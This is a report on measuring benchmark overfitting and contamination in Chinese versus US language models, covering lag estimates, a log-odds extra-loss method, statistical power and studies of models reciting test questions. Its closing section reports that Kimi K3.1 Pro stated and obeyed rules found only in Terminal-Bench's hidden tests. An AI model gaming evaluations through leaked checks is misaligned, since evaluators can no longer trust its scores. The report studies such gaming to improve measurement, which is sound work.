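# Held-out and fresh-benchmark tests of overfitting in Chinese AI models

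## Published lag estimates and how benchmarks can mislead them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. They also combine many benchmarks to estimate the lag between the best Chinese and American models, which is the number of months since the best US models first reached the level the best Chinese models have now. Most estimates published since late 2025 fall between three and seven months. Most also use benchmarks whose questions anyone can download, so a developer may train a model on the test itself, knowingly or not. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the true lag is longer than the published estimates.

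### Chinese developers and open weights

Four Chinese companies recur in these comparisons: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Z.ai makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, a technology group, makes Qwen. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that developers downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times in six months, by a count from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and others also have their own model families.

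Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (weights) and anyone can download and run them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts them with models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the developer's online interface (an API). Publishing the weights makes commercial sense for a company short of computers because, as *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out, other organisations can then host the model on their own machines. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its capacity within three days.

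The research group Epoch AI observes that the gap between US and Chinese models closely resembles the gap between closed and open models, because the best US models are closed and nearly all the best Chinese models are open. Many analysts therefore measure the gap between open and closed models but describe it as the gap between the two countries. However, some open models are American. On Epoch's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024, and Amazon released the weights of a strong model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Some Chinese models are also closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of its November 2026 flagship, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, although Epoch's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available by API only. Comparisons limited to open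 weights leave out Qwen4-Max, which could matter because *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) places it ahead of both Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks.

Since mid-2024, the lag of open models in general has been a close substitute for the lag of Chinese open models. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a LessWrong analysis from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, measured the gap between open and closed models, then repeated the measurement with only Chinese open models. The results were nearly the same back to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind.

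### The headline figures

Three of the main estimates come from Epoch AI and use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The newest estimate, in machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different composite, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

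| Estimate | Comparison | Lag | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Last day the leading US model was at most one index point better |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models overall since 2023 | 3 months on average (3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) | Arrival of a leading model whose score is not significantly different |
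| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Last day the leading model was not significantly better |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and publicly available closed models | 93 days | First day a closed model matched or beat Kimi's score |

The seven-month and three-month average lags cover much the same years but differ partly because only one of them includes Llama 3.1. They also treat near-ties differently, which can change an estimate considerably. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

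Raschka's figure depends on the date it is calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the lag at launch was 52 days if counted from then. The estimate also depends on the choice of composite index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index it scored 55 at launch, above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Raschka preferred the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes comparisons over time unreliable.

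Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months on cyber tasks as of October 2026. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. All the index-based figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and US companies may be holding back stronger ones, a limitation that both Raschka and Epoch acknowledge.

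### Public, held-out, semi-private and fresh benchmarks

How far a developer could have prepared for a test depends on who has seen the questions.

- A **public benchmark** is one whose questions, and often answers, anyone can download. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is an example.
- A **held-out benchmark** is one whose questions the evaluator keeps from model developers, as the makers of SimpleBench and WeirdML do.
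- A **semi-private benchmark** is an unpublished test whose questions have passed through some companies' systems during testing. The ARC-AGI puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for its leaderboard belong here.
- A **fresh benchmark** is one that somebody wrote or collected after the tested model's training data was gathered, such as the problems of a recent mathematics contest.

Whether a benchmark is fresh depends on the model being tested. A contest held in June is fresh for a model whose data collection stopped in May, but that model's successor may have been trained on the contest's problems.

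Evaluators must send their questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, so every evaluation of a closed US model slightly exposes even an unpublished test. They can run open-weight models on another host, and the LessWrong analysis reports that Epoch, the evaluation group METR and the WeirdML team all use third-party providers for Chinese models for this reason. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, Epoch's largely unpublished set of very hard mathematics problems. The known leaks of unpublished questions therefore favour American companies, and would make Chinese models' lag on those tests look longer than it is.

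Epoch's current list of 59 benchmarks includes all eight that the LessWrong analysis classes as private: two tiers of FrontierMath, two versions of ARC-AGI, SimpleBench, WeirdML, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can finish) and a long-context reading test. Epoch's lag estimate is therefore based partly on private tests, and adding the whole difference between public and private results to it would be a mistake. It is harder to tell how much the private tests protect a particular model's score, because Epoch requires only four benchmark results to rate a model, and none of them has to be private.

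### Contamination, overfitting and selective reporting

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or paraphrased, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers gather training text from the web in bulk, and benchmark questions appear there in many places besides the original file, such as discussions and published transcripts of other models' attempts. Epoch AI tries to keep its own transcripts out of training data by putting them behind a check that blocks bots. It also warns that scores on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, need particular caution because many models have had extra training on mathematical material that may overlap with the test.

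A developer can also put test items into the training data deliberately. The effect on the score may be the same as when the items get in by accident, and an outsider who finds that a model can recite a question cannot tell from that how it got there. Whether the inclusion was deliberate matters for judging a company's conduct but hardly matters for correcting a lag estimate.

Training on look-alike tasks is more common. The developer collects or generates many problems in the style of a benchmark, trains a model on them, and uses the benchmark score to decide what to try next. Researchers call this hill-climbing. The training data need not include any test questions, and much of the gain may be real, because a model trained on thousands of software repairs has probably become better at repairing software. The gain is spurious only to the extent that the model has learned features specific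 to one test, such as its answer format or the kinds of trick that recur in it.

Overfitting to benchmarks covers the spurious part of all three. It is any gain on a known test that does not carry over to new questions of the same kind and difficulty, whether it comes from contamination or from training aimed at the test. Doing well on school mathematics and badly on research mathematics does not by itself show overfitting, because research mathematics is harder.

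Choosing which scores to publish is a separate issue, since it changes the public record but not the model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. According to scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. American developers' figures can also be too favorable. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. To limit the effect of cherry-picking, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, but 14 of its 59, most of them older tests, still rely on developer-reported scores.

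### When overfitting distorts a lag

Overfitting by Chinese developers makes a published lag too short only if it raises the scores of Chinese models more than those of the US models they are compared with. Suppose the best US models gain two points a month on some index and a Chinese model is eight points behind, which makes a lag of four months. If overfitting has added three points to every model, the real lag is still four months. If it has added five points to the Chinese model and three to the US ones, the real difference is ten points and the real lag is five months. If it has added three points to the Chinese model and five to the US ones, the real lag is three months. Tests therefore need to measure whether overfitting inflates Chinese scores more than US ones, which is a narrower claim than the familiar complaint that Chinese models are "benchmaxxed."

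Those US models are older, which introduces its own bias. A lag estimate compares a new Chinese model with an American one from some months earlier, whose training data was also gathered earlier. A benchmark published between the two data collections can have contaminated only the newer model. Some excess on the Chinese side could therefore arise even if developers in both countries behaved the same way.

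Chinese models' benchmark scores may overstate their ability. Chinese developers have kept close to the leading models with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Inflated scores might explain how they kept close, but so might efficient engineering or training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch lists inflated scores as a limitation of its four-month lag estimate, writing that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks". In the LessWrong analysis, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) derives a lag of only about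 4.4 months from METR's data, even though METR's test is one of those eight private benchmarks.

Amazon's launch of Ergo shows how easy it is to read too much into a difference between public and held-out results. Amazon (2026) measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3% on DeepSWE, a widely used coding benchmark. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. The reversal could reflect overfitting, but nothing establishes that the two tests are similar in kind or difficulty, and Amazon was promoting a competitor to Kimi with tasks drawn from its own business. Kimi also trailed Opus by 35.7% to 61.2% on Terminal-Bench Science, another common benchmark in the same announcement, so a large gap between the two models can appear without held-out questions.

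## How to measure whether Chinese models lose more

A fair comparison needs two tests of the same skill, one public and one unseen (held-out or fresh). An evaluator runs US and Chinese models on both tests under the same conditions and checks whether the US lead is larger on the unseen one. Most models score lower on new questions, so a Chinese model's drop is hard to interpret without US models' results on the same two tests.

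### Choosing the tests and the conditions

The ideal pair of tests comes from one pool of questions that the makers split at random, publishing one half and keeping the other private. Apart from chance, only exposure to the published half could then make a model score differently on the two. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, knew of no such split for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, so they built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. They drew three new ImageNet sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, varying only how readily human annotators had recognised the object. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original test on one set, 3 points below on another and 2 points above on the third.

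A test's answer format can affect scores as much as its content. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, found that Microsoft's small Phi-2 model scored 36 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than its result on MathQA, another such test, predicted. They suspected that the format caused the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* may have a similar problem, because its public and private sets have no benchmark in common and may therefore test different skills.

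Outsiders can judge whether two tests match only if they know how the makers built them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions secret and publishing its design, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American college admissions test.

The evaluator should also fix the prompts, tools, length limits and number of attempts, and use the same settings on both tests. A handicap that lowers Chinese models' scores equally on both tests, measured in log-odds, cancels out of the comparison, but a handicap on only one test does not. Taking public test scores from developers' announcements and scores on the unseen test from an independent evaluator is therefore risky, because each developer will have chosen settings that suit its own model on the public test.

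### The extra-loss formula

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. The extra loss is the growth in the US lead from the public test to the unseen one:

extra loss = (US log-odds − Chinese log-odds on the unseen test) − (US log-odds − Chinese log-odds on the public test)

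A positive number means that the Chinese model lost more. Here is an invented example, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Public test | Unseen test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model | 90% (2.20) | 80% (1.39) | 10 points (0.81) |
| Chinese model | 85% (1.73) | 70% (0.85) | 15 points (0.89) |
| US lead | 5 points (0.46) | 10 points (0.54) | |

The US lead doubles in percentage points, but the Chinese model's extra loss is only about 0.08 in log-odds. If its log-odds had fallen only as much as the US model's, it would have scored 71.6% on the unseen test instead of 70%. The extra loss therefore accounts for only 1.6 of the 15 points it lost.

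### Ceiling effects and the choice of scale

Percentage points are misleading here because the same fall in log-odds equals fewer points when a model starts near the top of a test. The US model's fall of 0.81 in log-odds takes it from 90% to 80%. The same fall would be about one point from 99% and 19 points from 50%. When two models both score well above 50%, the weaker one will usually lose more points even if neither has overfitted.

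On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the best model that Recht and colleagues tried fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The older model's larger drop, 8.1 points against 2.9, does not show that it overfit more, because in log-odds the better model's lead shrank by about 0.2, which is within sampling error. Researchers had also had longer to tune the newer models to the original test, so overfitting should have made the newer models drop further. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops probably came from slightly harder images.

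Even in log-odds, comparisons are unreliable when models score close to 100%. Epoch AI notes that a wide range of abilities produces almost the same score near 0% or 100%, and mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Suppose two models should score 99.5% and 98%, a difference of 1.40 in log-odds. If 2% of the key is wrong, they score about 97.5% and 96%, and the difference shrinks to 0.48. On an equally hard unseen test with a correct key, the difference would return to 1.40, and the weaker model would appear to have an extra loss of 0.92 even if neither model had overfitted. For its indices of ability in single fields, Epoch requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. The same limits would be sensible for both tests in a pair.

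The choice of log-odds also needs a defence, since another scale can reverse the answer. Suppose the US model again falls from 90% to 80% while a much weaker Chinese model falls from 60% to 48%. The Chinese model has lost two more points than the US one, but the extra loss is −0.33, meaning that the US model lost more. In relative terms the falls are 11% and 20%, which makes the Chinese model look far worse. (*The best Chinese LLMs offer* reports relative falls of this kind, as well as falls in points, for two years of a mathematics contest.)

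Economists face the same problem in difference-in-differences studies, which typically compare how two groups change after a policy reaches only one of them. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that such a comparison is valid on every scale only under restrictive conditions, such as when the groups are as good as randomly assigned. The split between American and Chinese models is nothing like random, so an analyst has to justify the choice of scale.

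The best justification comes from image recognition. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a straight-line relation, across many pairs of datasets, between log-odds on an original test and log-odds on a new one:

log-odds on the new test = w × (log-odds on the original test) + b

The constant b reflects how much harder the new test is, and it cancels when you subtract one model's score from another's. The slope w does not cancel, so the extra loss is zero for models without overfitting only if w equals 1.

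### Sharper tests widen every gap

A test with a steep slope separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, and this is the main trap in the method. The formula behind the Epoch AI index shows why. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability θ, the benchmark's difficulty d and the benchmark's slope a. In log-odds the prediction is a(θ − d). Subtracting the Chinese model's score from the US model's removes d, so a harder unseen test does not by itself create an extra loss. What remains is:

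extra loss = (a_unseen − a_public)(θ_US − θ_Chinese)

This is zero if the slopes are equal or the models are equally able. Otherwise, a sharper unseen test magnifies any lead the US model already had. In the invented example, an unseen test about 17% sharper than the public one would account for the whole 0.08. A less sharp unseen test would shrink that lead and could hide real overfitting.

*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021) describes the general form of this error. A fixed difference between two groups biases the comparison only if it affects one measurement more than the other. Here, ability has a larger effect on the test that better separates strong models from weak ones, so it biases the comparison.

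Sharpness depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. In a simple statistical model that Recht and colleagues use, question difficulty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the slope on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds, is proportional to 1/√(σ² + 1). If σ is 1.5 on the public test and 1 on the unseen test, every gap between AI models is about 27% larger on the unseen test. An evaluator could cause this unintentionally, for instance by leaving out questions that every model or no model gets right.

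Overfitting adds a second term. Let g be the amount that overfitting adds to a model's log-odds on the public test. Then:

extra loss = (a_unseen − a_public)(θ_US − θ_Chinese) + (g_Chinese − g_US)

The last bracket, the difference in overfitting between the two countries' models, is the quantity that matters for the lag.

### Matching models that tie on the public test

One remedy is to compare a US and a Chinese model with the same public score. If neither has overfitted, they have equal ability and should tie again on the unseen test, however sharp it is. If overfitting has added more to the Chinese model's public score, that model is weaker and will trail on the unseen test by (a_unseen / a_public)(g_Chinese − g_US). A difference in sharpness between the two tests can therefore exaggerate or understate a real effect, but it cannot create one.

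The matching US model will often be older than the Chinese one, which introduces the same bias as in a lag estimate. Using a smaller US model released at about the same time as the Chinese one avoids this bias, though small and large models may differ in other ways.

Matching is vulnerable to regression to the mean. A public score depends partly on luck, such as whether the questions happen to suit the model. If Chinese models are weaker on average, then when a Chinese model ties with a US model, the Chinese model is more likely to have been lucky and the US model unlucky. This luck does not carry over to new questions. Suppose US models lead by 0.5 in log-odds on average, and luck makes up a fifth of the variance in public scores within each country. Pairs that tie on the public test will then show an average US lead of 0.1 on an unseen test that separates models equally well. This lead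 appears without any overfitting, and it is larger than the whole extra loss in the invented example. Zeldow and Hatfield warn that, for this reason, matching on earlier results reduces bias in some studies and creates it in others.

A longer public test and repeated runs reduce the luck. The evaluator can also choose pairs using half of the public questions and calculate the extra loss from the other half. The US lead that reappears on the second half is regression to the mean, and the formula subtracts it. That lead brings back some of the sharpness problem, but only in proportion to its size.

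If few models tie on the original test, a fitted line can replace matching. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. To allow for the different starting points, they fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 ordinary image classifiers, converted to log-odds, and measured how far other models lay above or below it. Here, the line would be fitted to the US models, and Chinese models that had overfitted more would lie below it.

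ConStat works in the other direction and predicts the public score from the unseen one. In its illustration, a model that scores 60% on the unseen test is expected to score 37% on the public test but scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. It flagged 98% of these models when they compared the original benchmark with newly generated questions. If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat measures only the excess over them. That is a drawback when auditing a single company, but a lag estimate needs this excess, with US models as the reference.

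Noise in the public scores flattens an ordinary regression line fitted to the US models, which reintroduces regression to the mean. The line is also unreliable outside the range of those models' scores.

### How many questions and how many models

Recent contests are attractive as fresh tests, but they are short. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024, and found that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that over 50 runs on AIME 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model scored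 from 30% to 70%. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise. *evalci* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Repeated runs remove this noise, but the accident of which 30 questions the contest included remains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. The smallest difference between two models that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

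δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n]

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times each model answers each question. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure each model's randomness between runs. With Miller's illustrative values (1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each of the others), a test with 30 questions and one run can detect only differences of at least 34 points. Ten runs lower that minimum to 19 points, but no number of runs lowers it below 17. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions, even with the randomness between runs averaged away.

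Extra loss is harder to measure because it compares two such differences, each with its own error. If both tests in the invented example had 30 questions and each model answered once, the extra loss of 0.08 would have a 95% interval from roughly −1.9 to 2.0. Detecting an effect that small would take about 40,000 questions per test. Detecting an extra loss of 0.5, which would put the Chinese model at about 60% on the unseen test instead of 70%, would take about 940 per test. These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question reduces the number of questions needed. This method does not help across the two tests, because their questions are different.

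How well a sample can show whether Chinese models in general overfit more depends on how many developers it includes. Adding questions only improves the measurement of the particular models tested. Models from one lab share training data and methods, so three Kimi models are not three independent pieces of evidence. Miller makes a similar correction for related questions, counting a group as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated. On one reading test, the correction tripled the standard error. By the same reasoning, twelve Chinese models, three from each of four labs, with a correlation of 0.7 within labs, provide about as much information as five independent models.

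The small number of leading labs therefore limits how precisely a study can measure the difference between the countries. If overfitting varies between labs with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and the study covers four labs in each country, the 95% interval for that difference would be about ±0.5 even with unlimited questions. Correcting one current lag for overfitting is less demanding, because that lag depends on one leading Chinese model and the US models it is compared with.

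### What would count as evidence

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should decide how large an extra loss would matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, which would lower the Chinese model's unseen score in the invented example by about six points. A 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.85, from matched models, would be evidence that the Chinese models had gained more on the public test. An interval from −0.15 to 0.20 would count against a difference large enough to matter, even if every model's score had dropped steeply. A clearly negative interval would suggest that the US models had overfitted more and that the published lag was too long.

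An interval from −0.5 to 1.3 would not show whether Chinese models lose more, and short contests will often produce intervals that wide. "No significant difference" would then not mean that Chinese and US models overfit equally. A larger percentage-point drop for Chinese models is also uninformative on its own, as is any drop measured without US models for comparison.

A positive result still needs a check for sharpness. The evaluator can repeat the calculation, replacing the Chinese model with a weaker US model that trails the stronger US model by the same amount on the public test. If the gap between the two US models grows just as much on the unseen test, the Chinese result is no evidence of extra overfitting. If the gap between the US models stays the same while the Chinese model falls further behind, sharpness is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be something other than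 overfitting, such as a faulty host that affected the Chinese model only on the unseen test.

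## Leaked test questions and rewritten benchmarks

Evaluators can test for overfitting directly by checking whether a model can recite test questions it should never have seen, or by writing new or altered problems that match an old benchmark and measuring how far the score falls. Both methods have exposed serious problems in some Chinese models. However, the most striking results of late 2026 come from tests on Chinese models alone, so they do not show whether US models have the same problems to a lesser degree.

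### Completing a question from its opening words

In a completion test, the evaluator cuts off a benchmark question partway through and has the model continue it. A model that wasn't trained on the question may still get a short or predictable ending right. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison, such as another model's results or the same model's results on questions too new to be in its training data.

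*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition-style questions, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama continued with a different question and answered the original one incorrectly.

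The table shows how often each model saw the first 60% of a question and reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 contest questions) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. The Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, before the two 2025 tests. If they were simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end, they should also have guessed some of the endings of the newer questions.

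A training experiment also gave evidence of memorisation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Other researchers had noticed that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama gained little or nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. They concluded that the earlier training with random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorised.

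This is good evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen2.5's training data, but it does not show how many points they added to its score. The only US model in the comparison was a small general-purpose one, so the results give little evidence about the leading US models of the time.

### Base models that recite whole test sets

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues applied a stricter test to four recent Chinese base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. A base model has finished its initial training on large amounts of text but has not yet been trained further to become a chat assistant or an agent. The researchers, from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, used 20 public benchmarks: seven of commonsense and general knowledge, five of reasoning and reading, four of coding,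 two of mathematics and two of science.

Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but removed the settings that normally stop it after its answer. Without those settings, a base model usually goes on to write more questions in the same format. Some of the models wrote real questions from elsewhere in the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full wording, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. The prompt contained no part of that question, so a match is stronger evidence of a leak than the completion of a half-finished question.

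ERNIE gave the clearest example. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it wrote out the next four in order, including the benchmark's own solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
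| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP (coding) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score, 20 benchmarks** | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| **Average with leaked items marked wrong** | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

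Leak rates were below 4% for every model on ten of the other 13 benchmarks and below 8% on two more. On the last, WinoGrande, all four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the questions. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues do not treat those matches as leaks, but the matches still count against the models in the adjusted averages.

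The last row of the table shows the "Anti-Hack" score. The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last and MiMo from second to third, while Hy3 rises to first and DeepSeek to second.

ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points greatly overstates how much it benefited from the leaks that the test detected, because the adjustment assumes that it would have failed every leaked question. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, yet ERNIE solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited. If ERNIE would have solved the leaked questions at the same rate as the others, its average across the 20 benchmarks falls by only about one point and it stays in first place. One point is probably too little, because ERNIE may also have memorised questions that it did not recite in full. For example, it recited the wording of 98% of HumanEval and correctly solved all six problems that did not count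 as leaks.

The gentler correction would still lower ERNIE's GPQA-Main score substantially, from 59% to about 50%, close to the 51% that DeepSeek and MiMo each scored. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the rest. GPQA-Main includes the questions in GPQA Diamond, a standard test for comparing leading models, so a leak there could directly affect a lag estimate.

Leaks do not explain all of ERNIE's lead, because it also had the highest score on MATH-500 (74.6%, against 69.2% for Hy3), and none of the four models recited a complete item from that test. The lack of recitation does not prove that Chinese developers have since removed MATH-500 from their data, because Qwen2.5 was not among the models tested and reciting a whole question is harder than completing a half-finished one.

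ERNIE was the worst case, but DeepSeek and Tencent had competitive base models with few detectable leaks, so a correction based on ERNIE would be wrong for them. The headline lag estimates are not based on any of these four models, and Qin and colleagues did not test the base models of Kimi, GLM or Qwen. They also tested each developer's model at only one point in time, so their results are weak evidence that leaks into base models are accelerating.

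### Testing closed US models

Qin and colleagues tested no US models. Their method needs a base model that will continue plain text without stopping, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer base versions of their leading models. Evaluators could run the same test on American open-weight base models, which would provide at least a partial comparison.

Closed chat models are harder to test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an attempt to test three of them: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. For each bug, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question the three models over 15 turns, using different prompts to draw out details they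 should not have known. A further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of one official fix. Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix, and Gemini gave details of a third, including line numbers, from little more than its task ID. OpenAI published examples but no leak rates. It tested no Chinese models and no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results show that leading US models are contaminated too, but not how they compare with Chinese ones.

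*BenchChecker* (2026) covers 159 leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified and on the Java tasks of a similar benchmark. Statistical tests indicated that every closed model in the analysis had trained on the software projects behind both benchmarks. Closed models also scored significantly lower on the tasks that remained after a filter removed the likely leaks. The remaining tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. If leaks caused the drop, US developers have also benefited from contamination.

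The difference in access also biases the record of known leaks. Outsiders can remove an open-weight model's stopping rules and examine the probabilities it assigns to each word, but they usually see only finished answers from a closed model. Researchers would therefore find more leaks in Chinese models even if leaks were equally common in both countries' models.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

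The most troubling evidence about a leading Chinese model concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, the subject of Raschka's 93-day lag estimate. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete on a computer's command line, then checks the results with tests hidden from the agent. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in early November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 stated rules found only in those tests in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 still followed the rule from the tests.

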